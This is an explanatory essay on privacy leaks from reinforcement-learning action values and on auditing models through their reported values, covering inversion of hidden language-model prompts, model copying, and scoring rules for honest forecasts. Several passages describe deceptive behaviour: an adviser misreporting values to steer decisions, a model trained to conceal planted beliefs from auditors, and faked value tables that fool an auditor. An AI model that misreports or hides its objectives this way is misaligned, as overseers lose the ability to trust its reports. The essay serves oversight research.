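Some learning methods already add noise to their value estimates to encourage exploration. Lu, Gajane and colleagues prove that this noise can provide joint privacy without any extra. For S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and K people, they define ε as

ε = x + 2√(x · ln(1/δ)), where x = 2AK / (H² · ln(2HSA))

This protection weakens as more people take part. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a δ of 1 in 100,000, ε is about 6 after 100 people and about 122 after 10,000. The proof also assumes that the neighbouring users visit the same states and take the same actions, so only their rewards differ. In a medical system, the states would include symptoms and test results, which this guarantee does not protect.

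## What does a report reveal about the person it concerns, and can it be trimmed?

The methods in the previous section protect the people whose records a model learned from, but not the next patient it advises. The model has to use that patient's record to give useful advice, so its action values depend on the record's contents. Rio and colleagues list medical histories, financial records and browsing histories among the private information that a model's states may include.

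The patient and the doctor usually already know what is in the record. The risk comes from other recipients of the values, such as a scheduling program, an insurer that approves treatments or the company that hosts the software.

### One patient, two treatments

Suppose a model compares two treatments for a patient who may have a second condition. The second condition makes treatment A less effective and has no effect on treatment B.

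| | Value of A | Value of B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the condition | 7.0 | 5.0 | A |
| With the condition | 5.2 | 5.0 | A |

The recommendation reveals nothing about the condition because A is best either way, but the values reveal it completely to anyone who knows what the two numbers mean. A recipient could work that out from reports on a few other patients. In practice, old age or another illness might also lower A's value to 5.2, in which case the recipient would learn only that the patient has one of several problems.

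Under a theorem called the data-processing inequality, nothing computed from the values alone can reveal more about the record than the values do, so the chosen action can't either. It may reveal less, as it does here, or just as much, if the condition changes which treatment is best. The theorem doesn't cover a doctor who has also examined the patient, because that doctor's choice of B may reveal information the model was never given.

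Researchers measure this kind of leak in bits of mutual information, the average amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds provides one bit of information. If half of all patients have the condition, the exact values leak one bit about it and the recommendation leaks none.

### Adding noise to the values

A designer can add random noise to each value before releasing it. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.9, and an observer starts at even odds. The observer does best by guessing that the patient has the condition if A's reported value is below 6.1, halfway between the true values of 5.2 and 7.0. Each true value is one standard deviation from that threshold, so the guess is right 84% of the time. Averaging four independent answers halves the noise's standard deviation, which makes the guess right 98% of the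 time.

The noise also causes mistakes in treatment. A chooser compares two noisy values, so the error in the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27. Without the condition, the true gap is 2.0 and the chooser picks B about 6% of the time. With the condition, the gap is only 0.2 and the chooser picks B 44% of the time. The average cost is

½ × (0.06 × 2.0 + 0.44 × 0.2) ≈ 0.1

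Here is the same calculation for three amounts of noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Observer right after one answer | After four answers | After seeing only the choice | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.9% | almost 100% | 66% | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 84% | 98% | 69% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 62% | 73% | 58% | 0.37 |

The fourth column shows an unwanted side effect of the noise. Without noise, an observer who sees only the chosen treatment learns nothing about the condition. With noise, the chooser picks B much more often for patients who have the condition than for those who don't, so the choice is evidence of the condition. At a standard deviation of 0.9, an observer who sees B can be 88% sure that the patient has it. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the choice still reveals less than the noisy values do.

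A better design makes the recommendation from the exact values and adds noise only to the numbers on display. The recommendation is then always A, and following it loses no value. The displayed numbers still let an observer guess right 84% of the time.

If only 1 patient in 100 has the condition, a reported value of 5.2 for A, with the same noise of 0.9, raises the probability that this patient has it to about 7%.

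Repeated answers are a harder problem. A clinic could reuse the same noise for each patient's record, as Wang and Hegde do for each state, but the record changes between visits. If the system draws new noise for each visit, an observer can average the answers to reduce the noise. If it keeps the old noise, an observer who sees A's value fall by exactly 1.8 can tell that the patient has developed the condition.

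### Other ways to trim a report

The next table compares the other options for the same patient. The cost column assumes that the chooser tosses a coin when two treatments are tied or are both on the list.

| What the recipient sees | Without the condition | With the condition | Observer right | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 7.0, 5.0 | 5.2, 5.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Action only | A | A | 50% | 0 |
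| Ranking | A, B | A, B | 50% | 0 |
| Treatments within 0.5 of the best | A | A or B | 100% | 0.05 |
| Treatments within 2.5 of the best | A or B | A or B | 50% | 0.55 |
| Values rounded to the nearest 1 | 7, 5 | 5, 5 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Values rounded to the nearest 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 50% | 0.55 |

Near-equal sets contain no numbers, but they can still reveal the patient's condition. B is on the shorter list only if the patient has the condition. In this example, a wider margin hides the condition, but only by adding a much worse treatment to the list. In the sepsis study by Tang and colleagues, an observer who saw whether the doctor had a choice of treatments could rule out half of the patient states.

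Rounding the values has the same weakness. After fine rounding, a reader can still tell the two cases apart. Rounding coarse enough to hide the condition also makes the treatments' values equal, so the reader can't tell which treatment is better. A designer could fix this by releasing the recommendation along with the coarse values, but the values would then add almost nothing to it.

Rankings are safe in this example only because there are two treatments. Suppose a third treatment, C, has a value of 4.0 without the condition and 5.1 with it. The ranking changes from A, B, C to A, C, B, which reveals the condition even though the best treatment is the same. With 25 treatments, as in the sepsis study, a patient's condition can change the ranking in many more ways.

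Limiting the number of queries prevents an observer from averaging away the noise, but it can't protect values reported without noise, since a single answer reveals them. The limit also hurts honest users. With a noise of 0.9, a chooser who could average four answers would cut the average loss from 0.10 to about 0.04. A doctor may also have good reasons to ask again, such as to find out how the values would change if the patient's blood pressure fell.

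Releasing only the action loses no value, provided the model's reward includes everything the patient cares about. Suppose a patient dislikes A's side effects enough to give up one point of value to avoid them. If this patient doesn't have the condition, A is still better by 1.0, but if they do, B is better by 0.8. A patient who sees only the recommendation and doesn't know whether they have the condition would do best to take A every time, and would lose 0.4 on average.

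Trimming the report cannot hide the condition from this patient and still allow the right choice, because the right choice depends on the condition. If the system asked about the side effects first and then returned a single recommendation, anyone who knew the patient's preference could still infer the condition from a recommendation of B. A more practical solution is to give the patient and the doctor the full values and send the insurer only the chosen treatment.

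### Thermostats and virtual classrooms

Studies of real leaks have mostly looked at actions. In *adaPARL* (Taherisadr, Stavroulakis and Elmalaki, 2023), a trusted device in a home or classroom observes a person, chooses an action and sends only that action to a cloud server. An eavesdropper on the server tries to infer what the person is doing. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the server has to decrypt the action to carry it out. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) list encryption and differential privacy among the main protections for reinforcement learning, but encryption can keep a report only from outsiders, not from its recipient.

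The first test simulated a smart thermostat in the homes of three people with different routines. At any time, each person was asleep, relaxing, doing housework or out. The model learned which temperature setting suited each activity. The mutual information between the setting and the activity averaged 1.45 bits, out of a possible 2 bits for four equally likely activities. For the person with a moderately regular routine, the eavesdropper sorted the settings into four groups that matched the actual activities 86% of the time. The groups had no labels, but anyone who knows how people use heating could guess which one meant the house was empty.

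The second test used 15 real people who watched lectures on a laptop or a virtual-reality headset. A brain-activity sensor and a questionnaire placed each person in one of eight states, based on alertness, fatigue and dizziness. The model could offer a break, switch the headset on or off, change the content or do nothing. For the participant whose results Taherisadr and colleagues plot, the actions leaked about 1.5 bits of information on the state. This figure is less certain than the one for the thermostat because each lecture had only about five decision points, and estimates of mutual information from small samples tend to be too high.

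Both figures are for a single decision. A sequence of actions may reveal more, since people tend to sleep at the same time every night. By the data-processing inequality, the action values behind these choices would leak at least as much as the actions themselves. For example, if the same temperature were best for two activities but by different margins, the values would differ even though the setting would be the same.

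Taherisadr and colleagues compared two remedies. One replaced half of the actions with random ones, which cut the eavesdropper's accuracy in the thermostat test from 86% to 65% but made the home uncomfortable. The standard deviation of the comfort score rose above 1, on a scale from −3 (very cold) to 3 (very hot) with a recommended range of −0.5 to 0.5.

Their own method, adaPARL, changes the reward instead. It first lets the model learn the person's preferences, then subtracts a penalty for the leak once the mutual information passes a threshold, such as 80% of its predicted maximum. The model therefore learns to choose actions that depend less on the person's state. In the thermostat test, this cut the eavesdropper's accuracy to about 50% before discomfort reached the same level. In the classroom, accuracy averaged 44% and quiz scores fell by 15%. The researchers calculated from recorded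 sessions that random actions would still have left accuracy at 60% to 65% after a 60% fall in scores.

This is a much better trade-off, but the penalty depends only on the actions. It does not train the model to produce similar values across states, so it would not make those values safe to publish.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

The best evidence on how much more scores reveal than choices comes from language models, where the scores are token probabilities and the private record is the prompt. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities that Llama 2 gave to every possible next token. From a single set of probabilities, it recovered 23% of the prompts to the chat version word for word. A similar model given only the chat version's output text recovered none exactly, though it often got many of the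 right words.

The prompts in these experiments were at most 64 tokens long, far shorter than a medical history. Names were also hard to recover. In one case, the reconstruction reproduced the form of a question about a novel and a prize but replaced *Of Mice and Men* with *The Catcher in the Rye*.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used the probabilities from many steps of the answer instead of only the first. This raised exact recovery for the same chat model to 51%. On programming prompts, it reached 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. Later steps help because a model often repeats or paraphrases parts of the prompt as it writes. Recovery was lower for the newer Llama 3, at 33%, and much less accurate for the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots.

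Releasing only some of a language model's scores can still reveal the rest, because the model calculates all of them from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Nazir and colleagues point out that a few thousand scores are therefore usually enough to work out the others. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that about 4,600 scores contain as much information as all 100,277, so an interface that withheld 95% of the scores could still reveal all of them. Trimming may therefore be less safe than the results of Morris and colleagues suggest, since their reconstructions were poor unless they had almost all of the probabilities. Interfaces usually list only the top few tokens, but users can sometimes rebuild the missing scores with repeated queries if they can adjust the probabilities of chosen tokens. Providers can prevent this by removing the adjustment feature, but some customers use it for legitimate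 purposes.

Morris and colleagues write that the only foolproof protection is to release only text and choose tokens without randomness. Even then, the answer can make the prompt obvious, as in their example, where "Bogota" suggests a question about the capital of Colombia. In Nazir and colleagues' comparison, a later method that uses only text exactly recovered 21% of the prompts to Llama 2's chat version, nearly as many as the original method recovered using probabilities.

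The attacker may be someone other than the person who typed the prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers a model that runs across several computers, where the owner of the last computer sees one answer and tries to recover a stranger's prompt. It treats this separately from the case of a user who questions a chatbot many times to learn its hidden instructions. This matters for trimming because a limit on queries can slow that user but not the computer's owner, who sees only one answer.

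### Leaks from shared training

Some systems expose private cases before they release any report. In federated learning, many robots train a shared model without uploading their data. Each sends a central server only a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the model's weights should change given what the robot has just seen.

Li, Ding and Zhao (2023), in *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots*, showed that a gradient can contain enough information to rebuild the scene. They tested 240 samples from simulated bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. For a robot trained by Q-learning, they identified the action correctly every time and recovered its predicted value with an average error of about 1%. They also rebuilt recognizable colour images of the rooms and depth images that revealed the rooms' sizes.

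The conditions in these experiments favoured the attacker. Each gradient came from a single sample, the network was untrained, and the attacker knew its exact structure and weights. Li, Ding and Zhao acknowledge that larger batches of data would reduce the quality of the reconstruction. The result also doesn't mean that someone could rebuild a bedroom from reported action values. A gradient contains one number for every weight in the network. This robot's report would contain only seven numbers, one for each possible movement, while each image had 22,500 pixels.

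Cooperating programs may also need to share values. In value decomposition, the value of a team's joint action is the sum of the values that its members calculate from their own observations. *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws on additive secret sharing, which lets teammates add up their numbers without showing them to each other. Each member splits its number into random pieces that add up to it and gives one piece to each teammate. The members then add up the pieces they hold and publish only those sums.

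Suppose three clinics with values of 7.0, 5.2 and 6.0 use secret sharing to compute their total. They can all learn that it is 18.2, but no clinic can work out another's value on its own. If two of them worked together, they could subtract their values from the total and get the third's exactly. With only two clinics, each could do this alone. Secret sharing protects the steps of the calculation, but it doesn't prevent anyone from inferring values from the result.

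### Copying a model from its actions

Releasing only the action protects the patient in the example, but it doesn't stop a recipient from copying the model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines model extraction as an attack in which someone sends a deployed model many inputs and trains a copy on its outputs, without seeing its parameters or training data.

*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) was an early demonstration that a reinforcement learning program can be attacked through a copy trained on its behavior. Behzadan and Hsu recorded between 1,000 and 5,000 steps of programs balancing a pole and trained copies on them. The copies were imperfect but good enough to plan disturbances that made the original programs lose almost all of their score. More recorded steps made the copies more useful. When a copy of one program was trained on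 5,000 steps, misleading inputs designed for the copy also fooled the original an average of 175 times per 500 steps, compared with about 3 times when it was trained on 1,000. Behzadan and Hsu assumed that the attacker could also see every reward, which an ordinary user of an advisory system can't.

A year later, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, copied a model without its confidence scores or any knowledge of how it had been trained. They first identified its learning method from the order of its actions, choosing among five candidates with an average accuracy of 82% on the same pole-balancing task. They then trained a copy using that method. The best copies earned the same reward as the original, and for one learning method the copy's action probabilities closely matched the original's in 97% of states. Copies that used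 the wrong learning method rarely earned high rewards. Copying also removed a hidden pattern of behaviour that the owner had planted to prove ownership.

Chen, Guo and colleagues point out that rounding or withholding confidence scores can't stop an attack that never uses them. However, they measured the quality of the copies only on pole balancing, which has two actions. Copying a treatment policy with 25 actions would probably take far more observations. Action values should make copying easier, because each report would give the model's values for all 25 treatments instead of just showing which one it recommends.

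*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that research on extracting reinforcement learning models is still limited and that most deployed models reveal only discrete actions. It describes a more recent method, Stealthy Imitation, which compares its copy with the original to work out which situations the original normally faces, then concentrates its queries there. Otherwise, a copier with no access to a hospital's patients would waste many queries on unrealistic cases.

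Some defences try to make the actions themselves less useful to a copier. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) describes training a group of policies that each perform nearly as well as possible but are meant to be useless to an observer who imitates the whole group. For example, if one robot passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, a copier who averages the two would drive into it. The defence should work less well if the copier can tell which policy produced each action.

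*Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2021) describes a single policy that sometimes picks at random from the other actions within a set margin of the best. If it does this 40% of the time with a margin of 0.5, the expected loss is at most 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 per decision. In three simple games, imitations trained on the randomized behaviour generally did worse than ordinary imitations early in training, so the method seems to slow copying more than prevent it.

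This defence would expose the condition of the patient in the example. With those settings, the model would always choose A for a patient without the condition, because B is 2.0 points worse. For a patient with the condition, B is within the margin, and the model would choose it 40% of the time. Anyone who saw the model choose B would therefore know that the patient had the condition, even without seeing any values.

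## Can an overseer use reported values to check what a model is pursuing?

A leak that worries a model's owner can help the people who check the model, such as the developer's safety team, a regulator or an outside auditor. An overseer who only watches the model act learns which actions it prefers in the situations it encounters. Action values also cover the actions it does not take, so they may reveal an unwanted preference before the model acts on it.

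Suppose the delivery robot could also reach the Lab by a shortcut through a ward where patients sleep. Its owners meant to penalize the shortcut by 30 points, but someone typed 3, so the robot values it at −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. The robot always takes the usual corridor, which is worth 7, so months of watching it would not reveal the mistake. If that corridor closes, the robot will go through the ward, because the Dock is worth only 5.4. An overseer who reads the reported values can foresee this, because the shortcut is valued at 6 when the intended penalty would have made it −21.

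A robot can report a strange value without having a strange goal. The estimate may be too high by chance, as noisy estimates often are, or the robot may have learned incorrectly where the shortcut leads. An overseer who is sure which rewards the robot trained on could investigate the second possibility by extracting the dynamics that its values imply, as Letcher and colleagues did.

### Splitting the reward into parts

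A value of 7 doesn't show what makes an action attractive. Reward decomposition shows this by training a separate set of action values for each part of the reward. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), engineers first split rewards in this way to make learning more efficient, and Juozapaitis and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the separate values could explain a model's choices. If c stands for a part of the reward, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the relation as

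Qπ(s, a) = Σ Qπ,c(s, a)

where the sum runs over all the parts.

Suppose the robot's 10 points for a Lab delivery consist of 6 for the parcel, the same as at the Dock, and 4 for a good rating from the scientist who receives it. The values in the Hall then split as follows:

| Part of the reward | To Lab | To Dock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Scientist's rating | 3.6 | 0 | +3.6 |
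| Corridor penalty | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 7 | 5.4 | +1.6 |

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to present such a comparison. A reward difference explanation is the last column of the table. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here it contains only the rating. An owner who wanted ratings to matter only in close cases would learn that they are the robot's whole reason for choosing the Lab.

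The parts sum to the total value only if they are all based on the same later choices. If each part were based on the choices that maximize it, being in the Hall would seem to be worth 5.4 + 3.6 + 0 = 9, although no route earns more than 7.

Splitting the reward need not harm learning. *Integrating Policy Summaries* reports that a program in a simulated highway learned about as well with a split reward as with a single one. The larger limitation is that designers have to choose the parts before training. A mistyped ward penalty would show up if the ward had its own column, but a goal the robot picked up by accident would not have one.

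A value can also be divided by time step. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) train a program to predict the expected outcome at each future step, for the best action and for worse ones. An overseer can then see the predicted timing of each reward or penalty, which helps in adjusting a reward function that doesn't match what people wanted.

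### What critics and reward models have revealed

Overseers can also study a critic that nobody designed to be explained. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines the critic of a program that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The program earns 1 point for each of 22 achievements and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. The researchers edited one detail of a game state at a time and recorded the change in the critic's state value. In 96% of their tests, the value was highest when a diamond was in view and the program held the iron pickaxe needed to collect it. A diamond out of reach did not have the same effect, so the critic had learned more than a link between diamonds and reward.

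The critic also helped explain why the program ended 69% of 10,000 games by walking into lava. Lava ends the game without a penalty, whereas running out of food or water takes away health points first. In 72% of these cases, the critic's value was negative just before the program entered the lava. Entering the lava is worth exactly zero, so if the critic was right, the program's other actions would have lost points on average. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the program stopped killing itself and got much better at the two hardest achievements.

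The critic's values correctly indicated that the flaw was in the reward, but the researchers had already seen the program walk into lava. Predicting this behavior from the critic before watching any games would have been a harder test, and closer to what an overseer needs.

Recent studies of language models have mostly examined the reward models that developers use to tune them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) took 50 pairs of answers scored by one such model and generated possible explanations for each preference. It tested these on altered answers and kept six that pointed to suspicious preferences, including those for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Training on data built from these findings made three reward models less susceptible to superficial cues and largely preserved their general accuracy.

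A more exhaustive method uses the reward model to score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used it to find biases concerning identity groups, which may be a side effect of training against harmful text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) applied it to ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of language model. The same developer had trained two of these models on the same human preferences, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest.

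Christian and colleagues found this pattern across 54 versions of the question and traced it to the token probabilities of the underlying language models. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference appeared again and was slow to fade. So an overseer can't learn what a reward model favours just by inspecting the preference data.

Christian and colleagues also found that the log-ratio between two language models, which an earlier section used to recover a reward, can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever write. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and another gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9. A token that goes from 10% to 60% gets only 1.8. They therefore multiply each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which shrinks the 6.9 to almost nothing and the 1.8 to 0.63. To test this,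 they trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words related to authority. The weighted score picked out those words better than any alternative they tried.

The closest thing to a real audit is an experiment in *Diff Mining* (2026). It used a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as chocolate in every recipe, and then trained to conceal them. *Diff Mining* compared logits to find which tokens the extra training had affected most. They included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that featured in another of the beliefs) and "AI", the theme of all the beliefs. It is encouraging that these tokens stood out despite the training to conceal the beliefs, but an auditor without the list of planted beliefs would still have to work out why "chocolate" mattered.

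### When the critic and the actor disagree

A critic estimates the reward it was trained to predict, but in a system with a separate actor, the actor may pursue something else on unfamiliar inputs. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a program runs past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call it goal misgeneralization when a program keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

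They then tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. The critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. An overseer who ran this test would have learned that something was wrong before moving any coins in the game.

But the overseer would have misjudged what the program was pursuing. Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the program could run through it. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the program reached the wall, it kept moving right. The actor seems to have learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, while the reward was for the coin.

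In training, moving right, touching the wall and getting the coin always went together, so the critic's values on ordinary levels could not have distinguished between them. To find the fault, an overseer has to think of showing the critic the wall without the coin. Reward models also face unfamiliar inputs. Pan and colleagues explain in their survey of reward models that, as a language model trains, its outputs become less and less like the texts the reward model learned from.

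The disagreement matters less for a model that only advises. If an outside decision-maker picks the action with the highest value, there is no separate actor, and the values determine which action is taken. A person who followed the CoinRun critic would stop at the wall. An overseer can therefore read such a system's values to see what its advice will promote, even if the designers intended something else.

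Changes to training can reduce the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains a program on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. It proves that a program can't misgeneralize in this way if its largest shortfall is small, but can if it only does well on average. In simple grid worlds, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

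An overseer could also read the actor directly, if its designers made it simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies in the form of decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions. In one task, a program had to reach a goal without touching lava. The tree clearly showed that the program had learned a route that suited only the training layout, and the program got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The tree is the policy, so an overseer reads exactly what chooses the actions, but large neural networks have no such readable form.

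### Nobody sees the outcome of an untaken action

An audit is attractive because it shows the values of actions the model doesn't recommend, but these are also the hardest values to check. Following the model's advice tends to correct values that are too high and preserve those that are too low. Suppose the robot reports 8 for "to Dock", which is too high. The outside decision-maker sends it there, it earns less than forecast, and further training corrects the estimate. If the robot instead reports 3, which is too low, nobody sends it to the Dock, and the mistake can last forever.

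Deliberate bias would go undetected in the same way. An adviser that wanted to prevent trips to the Dock could report a value of 3 and never be contradicted. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem with human experts whom a decision-maker pays for forecasts.

The usual payment method is a scoring rule, which calculates a score from the forecast and the outcome. A strictly proper rule gives an expert the highest expected score only for an honest forecast. One such rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the expert assigned to the actual outcome. It works well for tomorrow's weather, which doesn't depend on the forecast, but it can fail when the forecast guides a decision.

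Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that an expert advising a decision-maker can score better by misreporting a forecast. Hudson repeats their example in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). Action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time, and the decision-maker always takes the action with the better forecast. An honest expert gets an expected score of −0.69. An expert who claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time gets −0.56, because the decision-maker switches to B, whose outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker relies on one expert and always takes the action with the best forecast.

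### Why random choice restores honesty

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) solves the problem by giving every action some chance of being picked. The decision-maker picks an action at random with known probabilities, observes the outcome, and divides the expert's score by the probability of picking that action.

Suppose the decision-maker takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If A looks better, its score counts 90% of the time but is divided by 0.9, so on average it contributes its full expected score. B's score counts 10% of the time and is divided by 0.1, so on average it also contributes its full expected score. Whichever action looks better, the expert expects the same total as if the decision-maker had tried both.

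| Expert's forecast for A | Better-looking action | Expected score if always chosen | Expected score with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | A | −0.69 | −1.26 |
| 20% (false) | B | −0.56 | −1.48 |

Random choice removes the advantage of lying. Chen and colleagues compare the method to grading by a teaching assistant who has time for only one question per exam. If any question might be graded, and rarely chosen questions count for more, students have a reason to prepare for all of them.

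To keep the expert honest, the decision-maker must sometimes take the worse action. In the example, a 10% chance of B lowers the success rate from 50% to 47.5%. A 1% chance would lower it to only 49.75%, but the expert's score for B would then be multiplied by 100 on the rare occasions when it counted. Hudson adds that very small probabilities require huge amounts of training data, and that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. For example, a hospital could randomize between two treatments that seem about equally good, but not between a good one and a dangerous one.

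A decision-maker who never chooses at random can still get honest advice, but about fewer things. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* proves that when the decision-maker always follows the expert's recommendation, payments can strictly reward honesty about which action is best and its expected value, but about nothing else in the forecast of its outcome. Rewarding accuracy about other details would tempt the expert to recommend actions with predictable outcomes over better actions.

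The payments that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the outcome. Suppose each share pays $1 per point that the robot earns from the Hall, and the decision-maker offers shares at many different prices. An expert who knows that the best action is worth 7 buys every share priced below $7, which reveals that value. The expert then recommends the Lab because that makes the shares pay most, but has no reason to reveal that the Dock is worth 5.4. This is a serious gap for an overseer, whose audit was meant to use the value of the rejected action.

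### Two forecasters instead of one

Hudson's solution is to have two forecasters compete, each scored on its own accuracy minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action, because that makes the task easier for both. Hudson proves that the decision-maker can always take the best action and will get honest forecasts for it. In small experiments, training on this competitive score removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

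For the actions not taken, the forecasters do as well with small lies as with honesty. A large lie is riskier, since a rival could get the decision-maker to try the action and benefit from the exposed error. Hudson also describes a rule that makes honesty strictly best for every action. Under this rule, the decision-maker chooses an action the forecasters disagree on whenever there is one. The proof relies heavily on all the forecasters knowing the true probabilities, which two imperfect models wouldn't.

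Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, extend the idea to what a report leaves out. In their example, a company is choosing between old and new software:

| Outcome | Worth | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software is better, with an average of 7.6 against 7.45. If the report combines all failures and the company values each at 2.5, halfway between minor and major, the new software seems better, at about 7.8 against 7.1. The shorter report leads the company to the wrong choice even though its numbers are accurate. Reward decomposition has the same risk if designers combine penalties for harmless and dangerous effects in a single column.

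Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single expert include all the distinctions that matter and no more. They therefore add a second expert, who may split the first one's categories further and earns a bonus if doing so changes the decision. This gives the first expert a reason to include every distinction that matters. They demonstrate the method with language models that choose a few software tests to help a weaker model judge which of two programs is better.

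### Which models have a reason to mislead?

These results apply to a reporter that gains from the decision, which an ordinary critic doesn't. Q-learning adjusts each estimate to fit the recorded data and doesn't reward it for changing what somebody does. Such a critic can be badly wrong about untaken actions, but its training doesn't reward errors in a particular direction. Occasionally choosing actions at random would help here too, by supplying the missing outcomes.

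Hudson lists several ways in which a trained predictor could still come to steer decisions. It might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A developer might train many versions and keep the most accurate, which could favour a version that pushes users towards predictable outcomes, even if none was trained to do so. Or a model trained only on historical data might behave differently once its forecasts can affect events.

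An adviser may also care about the decision itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes payments that compensate such an adviser when the decision goes against its interests. These payments require some knowledge of what the adviser wants, which an overseer looking for a hidden objective doesn't have.

How much an overseer can trust a reported value depends on where it comes from. A value read directly from a critic is an estimate that training adjusted only for accuracy. A language model that writes "I expect 5.4" in an answer may have learned to write whatever earned a high reward, including through its effect on the reader, so that figure deserves more suspicion.

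### Showing auditors what outsiders cannot see

If an owner blurs or withholds values to protect the reward function, any auditor who gets the same report also loses information. The experiments above needed access to far more than recommendations. Naderi and colleagues edited game states and read the critic's output, Christian and colleagues scored a whole vocabulary, and *Diff Mining* used logits that commercial interfaces rarely return in full.

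One option is to show the public only the chosen action and let auditors query the full values under a duty of confidentiality. This works if the protection is applied only to the report, because the system still holds the exact values. It can't remove noise that the owner added during training to hide the reward function, because the system then has no exact values to show. Noise that protects only individuals' records is easier to reconcile with an audit, because it isn't meant to hide the reward function.

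Auditors need to query the deployed model itself. An owner trying to hide the corridor penalty could hand over a table that values "Deliver" in the Lab at 7.78 instead of 10 and "Wait" there at 7. Every recommendation would still match the robot's behaviour. "To Lab" would still be worth 0.9 × 7.78 ≈ 7, so the auditor's subtraction would give a penalty of zero. Only an auditor who knew the true reward for a Lab delivery, or could read the robot's own values, would catch this.

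Restricting access also has drawbacks. Each auditor is another person who could leak the reward function or the training data, and publishing a finding that the robot loses 2 points in the corridor reveals the secret. An auditor could instead publish only a verdict, such as whether every penalty matches a list that the owner filed in advance, but the public would then have to trust the auditor's judgement. Restricted access also means that fewer people look for faults. Christian and colleagues could study ten reward models because the developers had made the weights public, and auditors working confidentially might never have thought to ask about love and freedom.
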